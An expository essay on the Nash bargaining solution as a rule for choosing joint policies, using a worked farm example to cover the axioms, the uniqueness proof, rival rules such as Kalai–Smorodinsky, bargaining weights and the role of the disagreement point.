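# The Nash bargaining solution as a rule for joint policies, with the disagreement point fixed at the state in which no agreement was made

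## Joint policies, utilities and the bargaining problem

A bargaining problem arises when two or more parties can do better by acting together than apart, but disagree about how best to do so. An employer and a trade union negotiating over wages are in this position, as are two states negotiating over trade. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, used both as examples, and Osborne and Rubinstein (1990), in *Bargaining and markets*, trace the formal theory of bargaining to his work in the early 1950s. The Nash bargaining solution selects the outcome that maximizes the product of the parties' gains. This outcome depends heavily on the starting point from which those gains are measured.

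In an invented example, Ana and Ben farm neighbouring land. Separately, Ana would harvest 20 units of grain and Ben 40. If they pool their land, they harvest 100 units, which they can share however they like. Pooling produces 40 more units than farming separately, and the problem is how to divide the extra grain.

Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) write in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* that for years economists tended to agree that a list of possible agreements and two parties' opposed preferences could not determine who gets how much, and attributed the rest to a vague "bargaining ability". Nash departed from this view by making the outcome depend on the parties' attitudes to risk, meaning their preferences over lotteries whose prizes are the possible agreements and the result of failing to agree.

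Nash also idealised the two bargainers as highly rational, equal in bargaining skill and fully informed about each other's tastes. He wanted to work out what each should expect to get. Binmore and colleagues also aim to predict outcomes, and say that their theory has only peripheral relevance to what a just agreement would be or how a reasonable arbiter would settle a dispute. Someone who wants a rule for choosing a joint policy is closer to the arbiter's position, so an argument that supports the Nash solution as a prediction of what hard bargainers will do may be a weak argument for adopting it as a rule.

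### Utility functions and their arbitrary scales

A utility function represents one party's preferences by assigning higher numbers to preferred outcomes. Numbers that represent only the order of preference (ordinal utilities) are not enough for choices under risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows this with two gambles. The first offers even chances of outcomes with utilities 2 and 4, for an average of 3. The second offers even chances of 0 and 5, for an average of 2.5. But if only order matters, the best outcome can be assigned 10 instead of 5, which raises the second gamble's average to 5 and ranks it above the first, even though the order of preference among the outcomes is the same.

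Lotteries can be used to measure how much more someone likes one option than another. In the same encyclopedia entry, a traveller likes Cardiff better than Bangkok and Bangkok better than Amsterdam. We can offer the traveller a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with Cardiff and Amsterdam as prizes, and adjust the odds until the two are equally attractive. If this happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on the traveller's utility scale. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok gets 3/4. This is also the lottery's expected utility, which is the sum of each prize's utility times its probability.

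The method works only for preferences of a certain shape. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, on whose 1944 theory of games Nash drew, worked out which. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists five conditions:

- The party can rank any two prospects, or is indifferent between them (completeness).
- The rankings do not run in circles (transitivity).
- If one prospect is better than a second and the second better than a third, some mixture of the best and the worst is still better than the middle one, and some other mixture is worse (continuity).
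- Replacing a prize in a lottery with one the party likes at least as much never makes the lottery worse (independence).
- Only the final odds of each prize matter, however many draws it takes to reach them (reduction).

A party has a utility function that ranks lotteries by expected utility if and only if its preferences meet all five. Completeness is perhaps the easiest to doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of comparing two more people becoming literate with two more people reaching the age of sixty, and reports that many philosophers think rationality does not require anyone to be able to rank the two. A party that cannot rank some outcomes has no single utility function to put into the bargaining formula.

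Even for a party that passes, the zero and the unit of the utility scale are conventional. The traveller's utilities could equally have been 1 for Amsterdam and 5 for Cardiff, which would put Bangkok at 4, still three quarters of the way up. In general, if u represents someone's preferences, then so does au + b, for any positive a and any b. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. Ten degrees Celsius is 50 Fahrenheit and twenty is 68, so whether one temperature is twice another depends on the scale, but the point halfway between freezing and boiling is the same temperature on both.

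One party's units therefore cannot be compared with another's without some further assumption. Two travellers might give identical answers to every question about lotteries even though one would be delighted to go to Cardiff and the other considers it only the least bad option.

For Ana and Ben, let utility equal units of grain unless stated otherwise. This means that Ana is indifferent between 40 units for certain and a coin toss between 20 and 60. Every split of the full harvest gives a total utility of 100, so maximising the sum of their utilities doesn't favour any split over another. But Ana's preferences equally allow a utility of 2 per unit, and the sum is then largest when she takes everything. If we double Ben's utility instead, the sum is largest when he takes everything. A rule for joint policies must therefore either add a comparison between people or give the same answer on every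 permissible scale.

### Policies, and when to judge them

Parties rarely know everything that will matter when they make their agreement. A policy is a map from observations to actions, so it specifies in advance what a party will do for each thing it might observe. A farmer who will see either a wet or a dry spring, and can then sow barley or oats, has four policies available, one of which is "oats if wet, barley if dry". A joint policy specifies this for all the parties together, and it can cover how they share the harvest as well as what work they do.

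Suppose Ana and Ben put even odds on a wet and a dry spring, and that the pooled land yields 100 units either way. One joint policy gives Ana 30 and Ben 70 after a wet spring, and 50 each after a dry one. Ana's expected utility is ½ × 30 + ½ × 50 = 40, and Ben's is ½ × 70 + ½ × 50 = 60. The probabilities in these sums are the prior, the ones the parties hold before they have seen anything relevant. In symbols, the expected utility of a joint policy π to party i is

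U_i(π) = Σ_s P(s) · u_i(π, s)

where s runs over the possible circumstances, P(s) is the prior probability of each, and u_i(π, s) is the utility to party i of what the policy leads to there. A flat split of 40 to Ana and 60 to Ben in all weathers has the same pair of expected utilities. For the purposes of bargaining theory the flat split and the weather-dependent one are equivalent.

An evaluation is ex ante if it uses only what the parties know before the information arrives, and ex post if it uses what they know afterwards. The weather-dependent policy is worth 40 to Ana ex ante, and either 30 or 50 ex post. In a wet year, she may well regret signing.

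Whether Ana acts on that wish depends on how she chooses. An updateless agent picks the whole policy by its expected value under the prior and keeps to it after making observations. If Ana is updateless, she lets Ben have his 70 units in the wet year because that share is part of a policy she judged good as a whole.

An updateful party picks each action by its expected value given what it has observed so far. If Ana is updateful, then once she has seen the rain, the 50 units she would have had in a dry year no longer affect her choice, and she will try to keep more than 30 unless something else holds her to the bargain. A thought experiment called counterfactual mugging is a much more extreme case of the same conflict.

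### The feasible set and the disagreement point

Each joint policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates are Ana's and Ben's expected utilities, and these points make up the feasible set. If Ana and Ben can divide the grain as finely as they like and let some of it rot, the set is a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (100, 0) and (0, 100).

Nash assumed that the feasible set is compact and convex. Compactness rules out unlimited utilities and guarantees that quantities such as the product of gains reach a maximum in the set. Convexity means that every point on the straight line between two feasible points is also feasible, which holds if the parties can randomise between policies. If the harvest were a single indivisible prize worth 100 to whoever got it, Ana and Ben could still toss a coin for it, giving each an expected utility of 50.

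Lotteries are useful because many real agreements involve things that can't be divided. In one of Nash's examples, two people, Bill and Jack, barter without money. Together they own nine objects, including a book, a whip, a pen and a knife. There are only 512 ways to distribute the whole objects between them, and plotting the utilities of each distribution gives scattered dots. Allowing lotteries over the distributions fills in the space between the dots to form a solid polygon. Nash accepted that a fair bargain might therefore be an agreement to let chance decide who gains.

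The bargaining problem also needs a disagreement point, the combination of utilities from which the parties measure their gains. For Ana and Ben it is (20, 40), what they would harvest alone. *Bargaining*, a chapter of mathematics notes from Queen Mary University of London, defines a two-player bargaining problem as a pair (F, d), where F is the convex feasible set and d is a point in F that results if the players fail to agree. Nash used the freedom in each party's utility scale to set the utility of no cooperation at zero for both, which still leaves each party's unit open. He also considered only the simpler case in which neither party can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent, so Ana cannot threaten to trample Ben's barley.

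### Why efficiency does not choose a split

A policy is Pareto-optimal when no other policy would make one party better off and none worse off. This is the least controversial requirement one can place on a joint policy. It rules out any agreement under which grain rots, but it allows every split of the full 100 units, because from any such split Ana can gain only what Ben loses.

Nor does it help much to add that both must do at least as well as they would alone. Ana then needs 20 or more and Ben 40 or more, so Ana's share can be anything from 20 to 60. In whole units that is 41 splits, and in 39 of them both parties are strictly better off than alone. A few candidates, worked out for this example:

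| Ana's share | Ben's share | Ana's gain | Ben's gain | Pareto-optimal? | Principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 30 | 10 | Yes | Equal shares |
| 33⅓ | 66⅔ | 13⅓ | 26⅔ | Yes | In proportion to harvests alone |
| 40 | 60 | 20 | 20 | Yes | Equal gains |
| 45 | 50 | 25 | 10 | No, 5 units rot | None |
| 10 | 90 | −10 | 50 | Yes | None; Ana would refuse |

Both parties do better under the wasteful agreement in the fourth row than with no deal, but the efficient agreement in the fifth row leaves Ana worse off than no deal. A Pareto optimal agreement can be unfair, and this example shows that it can also be unacceptable to one of the parties.

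Equal shares, proportional shares and equal gains are each defensible, but they lead to different divisions. Equal gains may seem most natural only because both parties want grain, which gives their gains a common measure. Utility does not provide one. If we again count Ana's utility at 2 per unit of grain, equal gains in grain become utility gains of 40 for Ana and 20 for Ben. If Ana wanted woodland and Ben wanted grain, their gains would have no common measure.

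### The rule, and three choices inside it

The rule is to choose the joint policy that maximises the product of the parties' gains in expected utility, provided that no party's gain is negative. Each gain is measured from a fixed disagreement point, which is what that party would have had if no agreement had ever been made. No single work seems to state the whole rule. Maximising the product of gains comes from bargaining theory, and choosing an entire policy under the prior and then keeping to it comes from updateless decision theory. Work on dynamic games and household economics is relevant to what happens to such a bargain over time.

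Fixing the disagreement point involves three decisions. One is which state counts as no agreement. Ana might compare her share with what she would have had if she and Ben had never pooled their land, or with what she would get by leaving in the tenth year, after Ben has sold his plough and she has forgotten how to manage without him.

The value of the no-agreement state also depends on what information is used to calculate it. The 20 units Ana would get alone might be the average of 40 in a wet year and nothing in a dry one. If the year turns out wet, someone has to decide whether her gains are still measured from 20 or now from 40.

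The value of the disagreement point also depends on whose utility function is used, and at what time. Suppose Ana stops caring about grain and comes to care about woodland. The state in which she never met Ben has not changed, but she would now assign it a different utility than she would have when she signed the agreement.

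## The Nash bargaining solution

In symbols, with u_i for party i's expected utility and d_i for its utility at the disagreement point, the Nash bargaining rule is to

maximise (u_1 − d_1) × (u_2 − d_2) × … × (u_n − d_n), subject to u_i ≥ d_i for every party i.

Ana and Ben's disagreement point is (20, 40), and they have 100 units to share. If Ana gets a units and nothing rots, Ben gets 100 − a, so the product of their gains is (a − 20)(60 − a). This is zero at a = 20 and a = 60, and largest halfway between them. Ana therefore gets 40 units and Ben gets 60, so each gains 20 and the product is 400. Equal shares would give a product of 30 × 10 = 300, and shares in proportion to their separate harvests would give about 356.

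Counting Ana's utility at 2 per unit of grain doubles every product, so the same split still has the largest product. This rescaling can, however, change which split has the largest sum of utilities.

The two gains in grain are equal only because Ben gets every unit Ana gives up. Nash found that bargainers who can pay each other money also make equal profits when each one's utility is roughly proportional to money. In his barter example, Bill gives Jack the book, whip, ball and bat, and Jack gives Bill the pen, toy and knife. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5, but the units of each scale are arbitrary, so these numbers don't show that Bill did better.

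The formula fails without the constraint that nobody loses, because two losses also multiply to a positive number. If Ana and Ben let the whole harvest rot, Ana is 20 below her disagreement utility and Ben is 40 below his. The product is (−20) × (−40) = 800, twice that of the best real agreement. With three parties, one could gain at the expense of the other two and the product would again be positive.

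### The axioms

Nash did not argue for the product directly. He listed conditions that a solution should satisfy and proved that only one rule satisfies them all. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, sets out the modern version, which has four axioms:

- **Pareto optimality.** The rule always picks a Pareto-optimal point.
- **Symmetry.** If swapping the parties leaves the feasible set and the disagreement point unchanged, the parties get equal utilities.
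- **Invariance to rescaling.** Changing the zero or the unit of someone's utility function changes the numbers in the solution accordingly, and leaves the actual agreement alone.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** Suppose the rule picks some agreement from a large feasible set. If the set shrinks but still contains that agreement, and the disagreement point stays put, the rule picks the same agreement again.

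Nash stated three of these as assumptions about the solution and built the rescaling condition into his treatment of utility. He interpreted symmetry as equal bargaining skill. An arbiter could instead interpret it as impartiality, meaning that the solution should treat Ana and Ben the same when their positions in the problem are identical.

*Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* (Roth, 1977) shows that individual rationality can replace Pareto optimality without changing the result. Individual rationality must here mean that each party does better than at the disagreement point, because a rule that always selected that point would satisfy the other three axioms.

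A small example shows how efficiency follows. Suppose a rule gave Ana and Ben gains of only 10 each out of the 40 available. If both utility scales are halved, the available gains add up to 20, and by the rescaling axiom the rule must choose (5, 5). But the new feasible set lies inside the old one and still contains (10, 10), so by independence of irrelevant alternatives the rule must choose (10, 10). The same contradiction arises whenever a rule gives everyone something but leaves room for everyone to have more.

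### The uniqueness proof

Nash proved the result for two parties, in five steps.

1. Find the feasible point with the largest product of gains. Set both parties' zeros at the disagreement point and choose their units so that each gains exactly 1 at this point. The disagreement point is now (0, 0) and the point with the largest product is (1, 1).

2. Show that no feasible point has utilities adding up to more than 2. Suppose there were one, (1 + p, 1 + q), with p + q greater than zero. Because the feasible set is convex, the parties could also move a small fraction t of the way towards it from (1, 1). The product there is (1 + tp)(1 + tq) = 1 + t(p + q) + t²pq. When t is small enough the last term hardly matters, so the product is greater than 1. But 1 was supposed to be the maximum.

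3. The whole feasible set therefore lies on or below the line u_1 + u_2 = 2. Draw a square around it with one side on this line, symmetrical about the diagonal where u_1 = u_2.

4. Imagine that the square is the feasible set. By symmetry the solution lies on the diagonal, and by Pareto optimality it is the highest point there, (1, 1).

5. The real feasible set is part of the square and contains (1, 1). By independence of irrelevant alternatives, (1, 1) is the solution there too. Undoing the change of scales gives back the point with the largest product.

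The product rule does satisfy the axioms. Rescaling multiplies every product by the same positive number, and the largest product remains the largest when other points are removed. Convexity guarantees that only one point has the largest product, so in a symmetrical problem that point must lie on the diagonal.

The proof depends heavily on its last step. The real feasible set may contain far better possibilities for Ben than for Ana, but the proof replaces it with a symmetrical one. Anyone who thinks those possibilities should affect the split will object to this step.

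### The same solution as a weighted sum

The second step of the proof also gives another description of the solution. In the rescaled units, no feasible point has a larger sum of gains than the Nash point. A gain of 1 in those units is a gain of u_i* − d_i in the original ones, where u* is the Nash point. Converting back, the Nash point maximises

Σ_i u_i / (u_i* − d_i).

Calculus gives the same result for any number of parties. Maximising a product of positive gains is the same as maximising the sum of their logarithms, and the logarithm of party i's gain rises with u_i at the rate 1/(u_i − d_i). At the maximum, no feasible change can raise the sum of utilities weighted by these rates, because a small step in that direction would also raise the product.

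The multiplier 1/(u_i* − d_i) is party i's bargaining weight. In the barter example, Bill's weight is 1/12 and Jack's is 1/5, so an object should go to Bill if its utility to him is more than 2.4 times its utility to Jack. The pen (10 to Bill, 1 to Jack), the box (4 and 1), the toy (4 and 1) and the knife (6 and 2) meet this condition, and they are exactly the objects Bill ends up with. The ball (2 and 1) falls just below the threshold, and the other four objects are well below it.

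A party's weight depends on its utility scale, so a low weight doesn't mean that the party matters less. Doubling Bill's utility scale would halve his weight without changing who gets which objects. We can't use the formula to find the solution, because it contains the gains at the solution. Even when we know the weights, they don't always determine the split. Ana's and Ben's are both 1/20, so every full division of the grain gives the same weighted sum, and we still need the product to select 40 and 60.

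Any Pareto-optimal point in a convex feasible set maximises some weighted sum, so having weights is nothing special. Nash's contribution is a particular way of setting them. But the weighted form is very useful for joint policies, because expected utility is itself a sum over circumstances. With weights w_i,

Σ_i w_i U_i(π) = Σ_s P(s) Σ_i w_i u_i(π, s).

If the parties will be able to tell the circumstances apart, they can maximise a weighted sum of their expected utilities by finding the best joint action for each circumstance separately, using the same weights throughout. A product of expected utilities doesn't split into separate problems for each circumstance in this way.

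### Unequal bargaining powers

If we drop the symmetry axiom, we can give the parties different powers. The rule then maximises

(u_1 − d_1)^p_1 × (u_2 − d_2)^p_2 × … × (u_n − d_n)^p_n,

where the powers p_i are not negative and add up to 1. Kıbrıs reports that the rules of this form are the ones that satisfy all of Nash's axioms except symmetry. The bargaining weights become p_i/(u_i* − d_i).

When the parties are dividing a fixed surplus, as Ana and Ben are, each party's power equals its share of the surplus. With a power of 3/4, Ana gains 30 of the 40 extra units and finishes with 50. This is the equal division of the harvest, which earlier looked like a rival to the Nash solution. Suitable powers can give Ana any amount between 20 and 60, so anyone who proposes unequal powers needs a reason for them that is independent of the split they want.

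Powers do help with the question of who counts as a separate party. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) treats the moral theories that a person finds plausible as bargainers, and uses the person's degree of belief in each theory as its power. The paper notes that replacing a theory with two identical copies that share its power does not change the result. If all parties had equal power, adding a copy could change it. For example, if Ana had a sister who wanted exactly what Ana wanted, and the sister counted as a third party, the product would be (a − 20)²(60 − a), and Ana's gain would rise from 20 to 26⅔.

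### Are the irrelevant alternatives irrelevant?

Suppose instead that Ana and Ben would each harvest nothing alone, so the disagreement point is (0, 0). They still have 100 units to share, and by symmetry each gets 50. Now suppose that Ana has no use for more than 50 units, so the feasible set loses every point where her utility is above 50. The Nash solution is still (50, 50), since that point is still available.

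Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a rule that gives a different answer. It starts from the most that each party could get without pushing the other below its disagreement utility, which here is 50 for Ana and 100 for Ben. The rule then gives both parties the same fraction of their largest possible gain, and makes that fraction as large as possible. The fraction is two thirds, so Ana gets 33.3 and Ben gets 66.7.

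Nash defended his axiom by arguing that two people who consider an agreement fair should be willing to promise not to consider some other agreements, as long as the fair one remains available. The promise shrinks the feasible set but gives them no reason to change their minds. In the example, nobody was going to give Ana more than 50 units, so it seems odd that she should lose a third of her grain because an agreement nobody would have chosen is no longer possible.

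But at (50, 50) Ana has everything she could want, while Ben has half of what he could want. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt trace this worry to a 1957 book by Luce and Raiffa, who suggested that changing the most a player can attain changes the player's "levels of aspiration" and so might change the solution. *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (Nakada and Nakamura, 2025) quotes the economist William Thomson, who considered a contraction skewed against one agent and asked "why should the compromise be prevented from moving against him?" Nash's promise is most persuasive when the parties choose to ignore some options, and less so when the options disappear because of a fact about Ana.

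Kalai and Smorodinsky kept Nash's other axioms but replaced independence of irrelevant alternatives with individual monotonicity, which says that a party shouldn't end up worse off when the feasible set grows without raising the most the other party could get. The Nash solution violates this axiom. *Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem* (Kapeller and Steinerberger, 2017) gives an example in which the Nash solution moves from (0.7, 0.7) to (0.8, 0.65) when the feasible set expands. We can reproduce these numbers with agreements worth (0, 1), (0.7, 0.7) and (1, 0), and lotteries over them, by adding an agreement worth (0.8, 0.65). The product of the payoffs rises from 0.49 to 0.52. The second party loses, even though the most it can get for any given payoff to the first party is at least as high as before, so it has a reason to keep quiet about the new agreement. Under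 the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, the outcome stays at (0.7, 0.7).

The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule has a similar weakness. Suppose Ana finds a use for more than 50 units. The feasible set grows, and Ben's payoff drops from 66.7 to 50. Individual monotonicity doesn't rule this out, because the most that Ana could get has gone up. The egalitarian rule, which gives everyone the largest possible equal gain, never harms anyone when the feasible set grows. But it relies on comparing one party's units of utility with another's, which the other two rules avoid.

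| Rule | Choice when Ana is capped at 50 | Invariant to rescaling | Independent of irrelevant alternatives | Individual monotonicity | Nobody ever loses when the set grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | (50, 50) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (33.3, 66.7) | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Egalitarian | (50, 50) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest a weaker condition that they find compelling: adding or removing Pareto-dominated options shouldn't change the solution. Their example is a grant-maker with four applications, one of which proposes to inject rats with randomly chosen chemicals. None of the moral views under consideration favours this application, so the grant-maker should choose among the other three as if it had never arrived. This condition is hard to dispute, but with two parties both the Nash rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule satisfy it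 as long as the disagreement point doesn't move. The agreements that Ana's cap removes are Pareto-optimal, so people can reasonably disagree about whether removing them should change the solution.

Kapeller and Steinerberger prefer the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, partly because of a model in which either party can take a disputed item to a court that decides at random. Each appeal moves the disagreement point a small distance ε in a random direction. In one of their examples, the party that does less well under the Nash solution gains about 0.17ε per appeal on average. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, the same party gains only about 0.057ε², which is much smaller when ε is small. Both rules therefore leave some incentive to litigate, but the incentive is stronger under the Nash solution. This is a weak objection to a rule that fixes the disagreement point permanently, because an appeal then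 gains nothing.

They also cite Thomson's view that the Nash solution succeeded in economics more because it is easy to calculate than because of its axioms. That may be true, but ease of calculation has some value for joint policies. To apply the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, the parties have to know each party's best policy in the entire feasible set, including policies that nobody would seriously propose. A party could also improve its position by discovering an extravagant policy that raises its own maximum. To check a proposed Nash solution, the parties only need to ask whether any other policy has a higher weighted sum. On balance, this seems to me a practical argument for Nash's axiom, but it doesn't settle whether (50, 50) or (33.3, 66.7) is fairer.

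### Weaker axioms

Recent work by Nakada and Nakamura keeps only part of Nash's axiom. They consider rules that may select several outcomes at once, and for such rules the axiom has two halves. They keep the first half, which Thomson and most other critics attack. It requires that a selected outcome stays selected when other options disappear. They drop the second half, which requires that if two outcomes are both selected and new options arrive, either both remain selected or neither does.

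They object to the second half with an example. Suppose an arbiter can't decide between an equal outcome with low utilities and an unequal one with a high total, and so selects both. Then a new outcome becomes available that is better for everyone than the equal one but has a lower total than the unequal one. It would be natural to select the new outcome and the unequal one and drop the old equal one, but the axiom forbids this.

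With weaker conditions in place of the second half, they obtain a family of "coarse" Nash solutions. Some of these select every split that a weighted Nash solution would select for some bargaining power in a given range. If an arbiter thinks that Ana's power is between 0.4 and 0.6, for instance, such a solution selects every efficient split that gives her between 36 and 44 units. For each coarse solution, there is at least one weighted Nash solution whose selections it always includes. Weakening the axiom this way therefore makes the answer less precise but doesn't move it towards the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

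### Rules that look only at utilities

All of these rules use only the feasible set of utilities and the disagreement point. Kıbrıs notes that two negotiations with the same numbers must therefore have the same solution, however different they are physically, and that critics of cooperative game theory have objected to this. A coin toss that gives the whole surplus to either Ana or Ben has expected utilities of 40 and 60, so the Nash rule treats it as equivalent to a guaranteed split with those utilities. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise the same issue using the example of a donor torn between funding poverty relief and animal welfare. They doubt that people who want to split their budget would be just as happy to toss a coin for all of it.

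If Ana and Ben's utility functions are accurate, neither of them minds the coin toss. Someone who objects on their behalf must think either that the utility functions are wrong or that fairness depends on something besides each party's expected utility.

Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, make a more technical criticism. They ask whether an arbiter who ranks the alternatives and picks the best could have a ranking that satisfies the conditions for expected utility. Suppose Ana and Ben are bargaining over a single indivisible prize, worth 1 to whoever gets it. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules both select a coin toss, with expected utilities of (0.5, 0.5), and reject giving the prize outright to either party. The arbiter must therefore strictly prefer the coin toss to both of its possible outcomes. An expected-utility maximiser can't have these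 preferences, because a lottery is never better than the best of its possible outcomes.

Their alternative is to divide each party's gain by the largest gain it could have had, and maximise the sum. This makes the arbiter's preferences consistent, but it gives no guidance on the problem of the 100 units. Ana and Ben could each gain at most 40, so every efficient split between (20, 80) and (60, 40) has the same score. The alternative also uses only utilities and the disagreement point, so it doesn't answer the complaint that such rules ignore everything else. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, however, don't count violating the expected-utility conditions as an objection in itself.

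The indivisible prize reveals a practical problem. Suppose Ana and Ben toss the coin and Ben wins. If they apply the Nash rule again before handing over the prize, it selects another coin toss, and they could repeat this forever. To avoid this, they have to choose the policy "toss once, and the winner keeps the prize" and then stick to it.

### One bargain over the whole policy

Bargaining over whole policies can also be useful when no lottery is involved. Suppose Ana and Ben face two decisions, and in each one either Ana or Ben gets their way. Winning the first is worth 10 to Ana or 1 to Ben, and winning the second is worth 1 to Ana or 10 to Ben. Losing a decision and failing to agree are both worth 0.

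If Ana and Ben bargain over each decision separately, the Nash solution is a fair coin toss each time. Ana expects 5 from the first decision and 0.5 from the second, for a total of 5.5, and Ben expects the same total. If they bargain over both decisions together, Ana gets her way on the first and Ben on the second, and each gets 10.

The loss comes from the bargaining weights. In the first decision Ana's gain is 5 and Ben's is 0.5, so their weights are 0.2 and 2. In the second decision the weights are reversed. Ben's utility therefore counts for ten times as much as Ana's when he has little at stake, and a tenth as much when he has a lot at stake. A single bargain uses one pair of weights for both decisions, which leads to the exchange that makes both parties better off. The same is true if the two decisions are alternative circumstances, only one of which will arise. With even odds, separate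 bargains are worth 2.75 to each party in advance, and a single bargain is worth 5.

Nash's barter example shows an even larger loss. Every object has some value to both Bill and Jack, so whoever gives one away for nothing is worse off. If they bargained over one object at a time, and the owner kept it when they failed to agree, no object would change hands.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt discuss this dependence on scope as a problem for the Nash solution. In their example, Jenny is evenly split between utilitarianism and common-sense morality. She has to decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing extinction risk. Utilitarianism slightly favours killing the one and strongly favours the extinction-risk donation, while common-sense morality strongly opposes the killing and slightly favours helping the homeless. If she treats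 the decisions as two separate bargains between the theories, she tosses a coin for each. If she treats them as one bargain, she lets the two die and donates to reducing extinction risk. With their numbers, this is worth 9 according to each theory, whereas the two coin tosses have an expected value of 0.

The Nash solution's answer depends on which decisions Jenny includes in the bargain, so they argue that she ought to include all of them. But nobody can work out a bargain over every decision in a lifetime, and any smaller scope seems arbitrary. They tentatively prefer a version of maximising expected moral value to the Nash solution, partly because it avoids this problem when the theories treat the decisions as separable.

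The objection is less serious for parties choosing a joint policy, because the natural scope of the bargain is everything the policy covers. They may still be unable to calculate the exact solution, but they can estimate the weights once and use them for every decision, which is much better than working out new weights each time. If the estimate is somewhat off, the resulting policy is still Pareto-optimal, and the error only changes how much each party gets.

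The parties can still disagree about what the policy should cover. In the original farm example, with the disagreement point at (20, 40), suppose that Ben can let Ana use a track across his land. Her use of it is worth 10 to her and does not affect him. If they settle the track separately, she gets to use it and they divide the grain 40 to 60 as before, so Ana gains 30 in total and Ben gains 20. If they settle everything together, the product is largest when Ana takes 35 units of grain and Ben takes 65, so that each gains 25. Both results are efficient, but Ana would prefer to settle the track separately and Ben would prefer to include it in the bargain.

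## What the disagreement point does and what can serve as one

Suppose Ana drains a wet field, so that she would now harvest 30 units of grain alone instead of 20. The pooled land still yields 100, so pooling now adds 30 units instead of 40. The Nash solution gives each party 15 of those 30 units on top of what they would harvest alone, which raises Ana's share from 40 to 45 and lowers Ben's from 60 to 55. Ana gets 5 more units because she drained the field, even though she won't farm alone if the deal goes through.

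When two parties divide a harvest of 100 and utility equals grain, Ana's share is

½ × (100 + d_A − d_B),

where d_A and d_B are the two disagreement utilities. Each extra unit in her own fallback raises her share by half a unit, and each extra unit in Ben's lowers it by half a unit. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, point out that all the well-known axiomatic solutions, including the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, give these same numbers when risk-neutral bargainers split a fixed sum. In such cases the parties have more reason to argue about the disagreement point than about which solution to use.

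Unequal bargaining powers change how much the split responds to each fallback. If Ana has a power of 3/4, raising her own fallback by 10 units increases her share by only 2.5, while raising Ben's by 10 reduces her share by 7.5. A change in a fallback can also leave the split unchanged. In the earlier example where both would harvest nothing alone and Ana has no use for more than 50 units, raising her fallback from 0 to 10 leaves the split at (50, 50) because she already has everything she can use.

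### Changes that leave the solution alone

Some changes in the disagreement point don't change the solution. If Ana would harvest 30 units alone and Ben 50, the surplus is 20, each gains 10, and the split is again (40, 60). The point (30, 50) lies halfway along the line from the old disagreement point, (20, 40), to the solution. Every other point between those two also leads to (40, 60).

For any convex feasible set and any number of parties, moving the disagreement point part of the way towards the Nash solution does not change the solution. The move shrinks every party's gain at the solution by the same proportion. A party's bargaining weight is 1 divided by its gain, so all the weights rise by the same proportion, and the solution still maximises the weighted sum of gains. It therefore also maximises the product of gains. If another policy had a larger product, the ratios of its gains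 to the solution's gains would multiply to more than 1. Their average would then also be more than 1, so that policy would have a higher weighted sum, which is a contradiction.

We can use this property to identify which mistakes about the disagreement point are harmless. For Ana and Ben, overestimating both fallbacks by 10 units changes nothing, but overestimating only Ben's leaves Ana with 5 fewer units. In Nash's barter example, where Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, errors are harmless if they are in the ratio 12 to 5. The property also matters when the parties reopen an agreement after each has received part of its gain.

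Economists have based axioms on these responses. William Thomson studied the requirement that a party should not lose when its own disagreement utility rises. Hans Peters and Eric van Damme used the line property as an axiom in characterising the Nash solution, and Youngsub Chun and Thomson examined problems in which the parties don't yet know where the disagreement point will be. People who distrust independence of irrelevant alternatives can instead assess the Nash solution by asking how a good rule should respond when the disagreement point changes and the available agreements stay the same.

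### Deadlock and breakdown

So far, Ana's 20 units have been what she would harvest alone. In a real negotiation, that could mean what she earns each season while the talks continue, what she would be left with if the talks collapsed through no choice of hers (perhaps because the owner of a shared barn sold it), or an outside option, which she can have by leaving the talks for good.

Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, connected the choice of disagreement point to the bargainers' reason for settling. They studied two games in which the parties take turns making offers. The parties want to settle because they dislike delay in one game, and because the negotiations might break down in the other. Each game has a single equilibrium, whose outcome approaches a Nash solution as the pressure to settle becomes negligible, but the two games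 require different disagreement points.

In the simplest version of the delay game, Ana and Ben have 100 units to share and receive no income until they agree. Ana makes the first offer. If Ben refuses, a round passes and he makes an offer, and they keep alternating until one accepts, with no limit on the number of rounds. Each round of delay multiplies the value of any agreement by a discount factor δ, a little below 1. A threat counts only if the party making it would want to carry it out when the time came.

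Suppose that whoever makes the offer gets x. If Ben refuses Ana's offer, he makes the offer next round and gets x, which is worth δx to him now. So Ana has to offer him δx and has no reason to offer more. This leaves her with 100 − δx, which must equal x, so x = 100/(1 + δ). With δ at 0.9, Ana gets 52.6 units and Ben gets 47.4. With δ at 0.99, the shares are 50.3 and 49.7. As the rounds get shorter, the advantage of going first shrinks toward zero and each share approaches 50.

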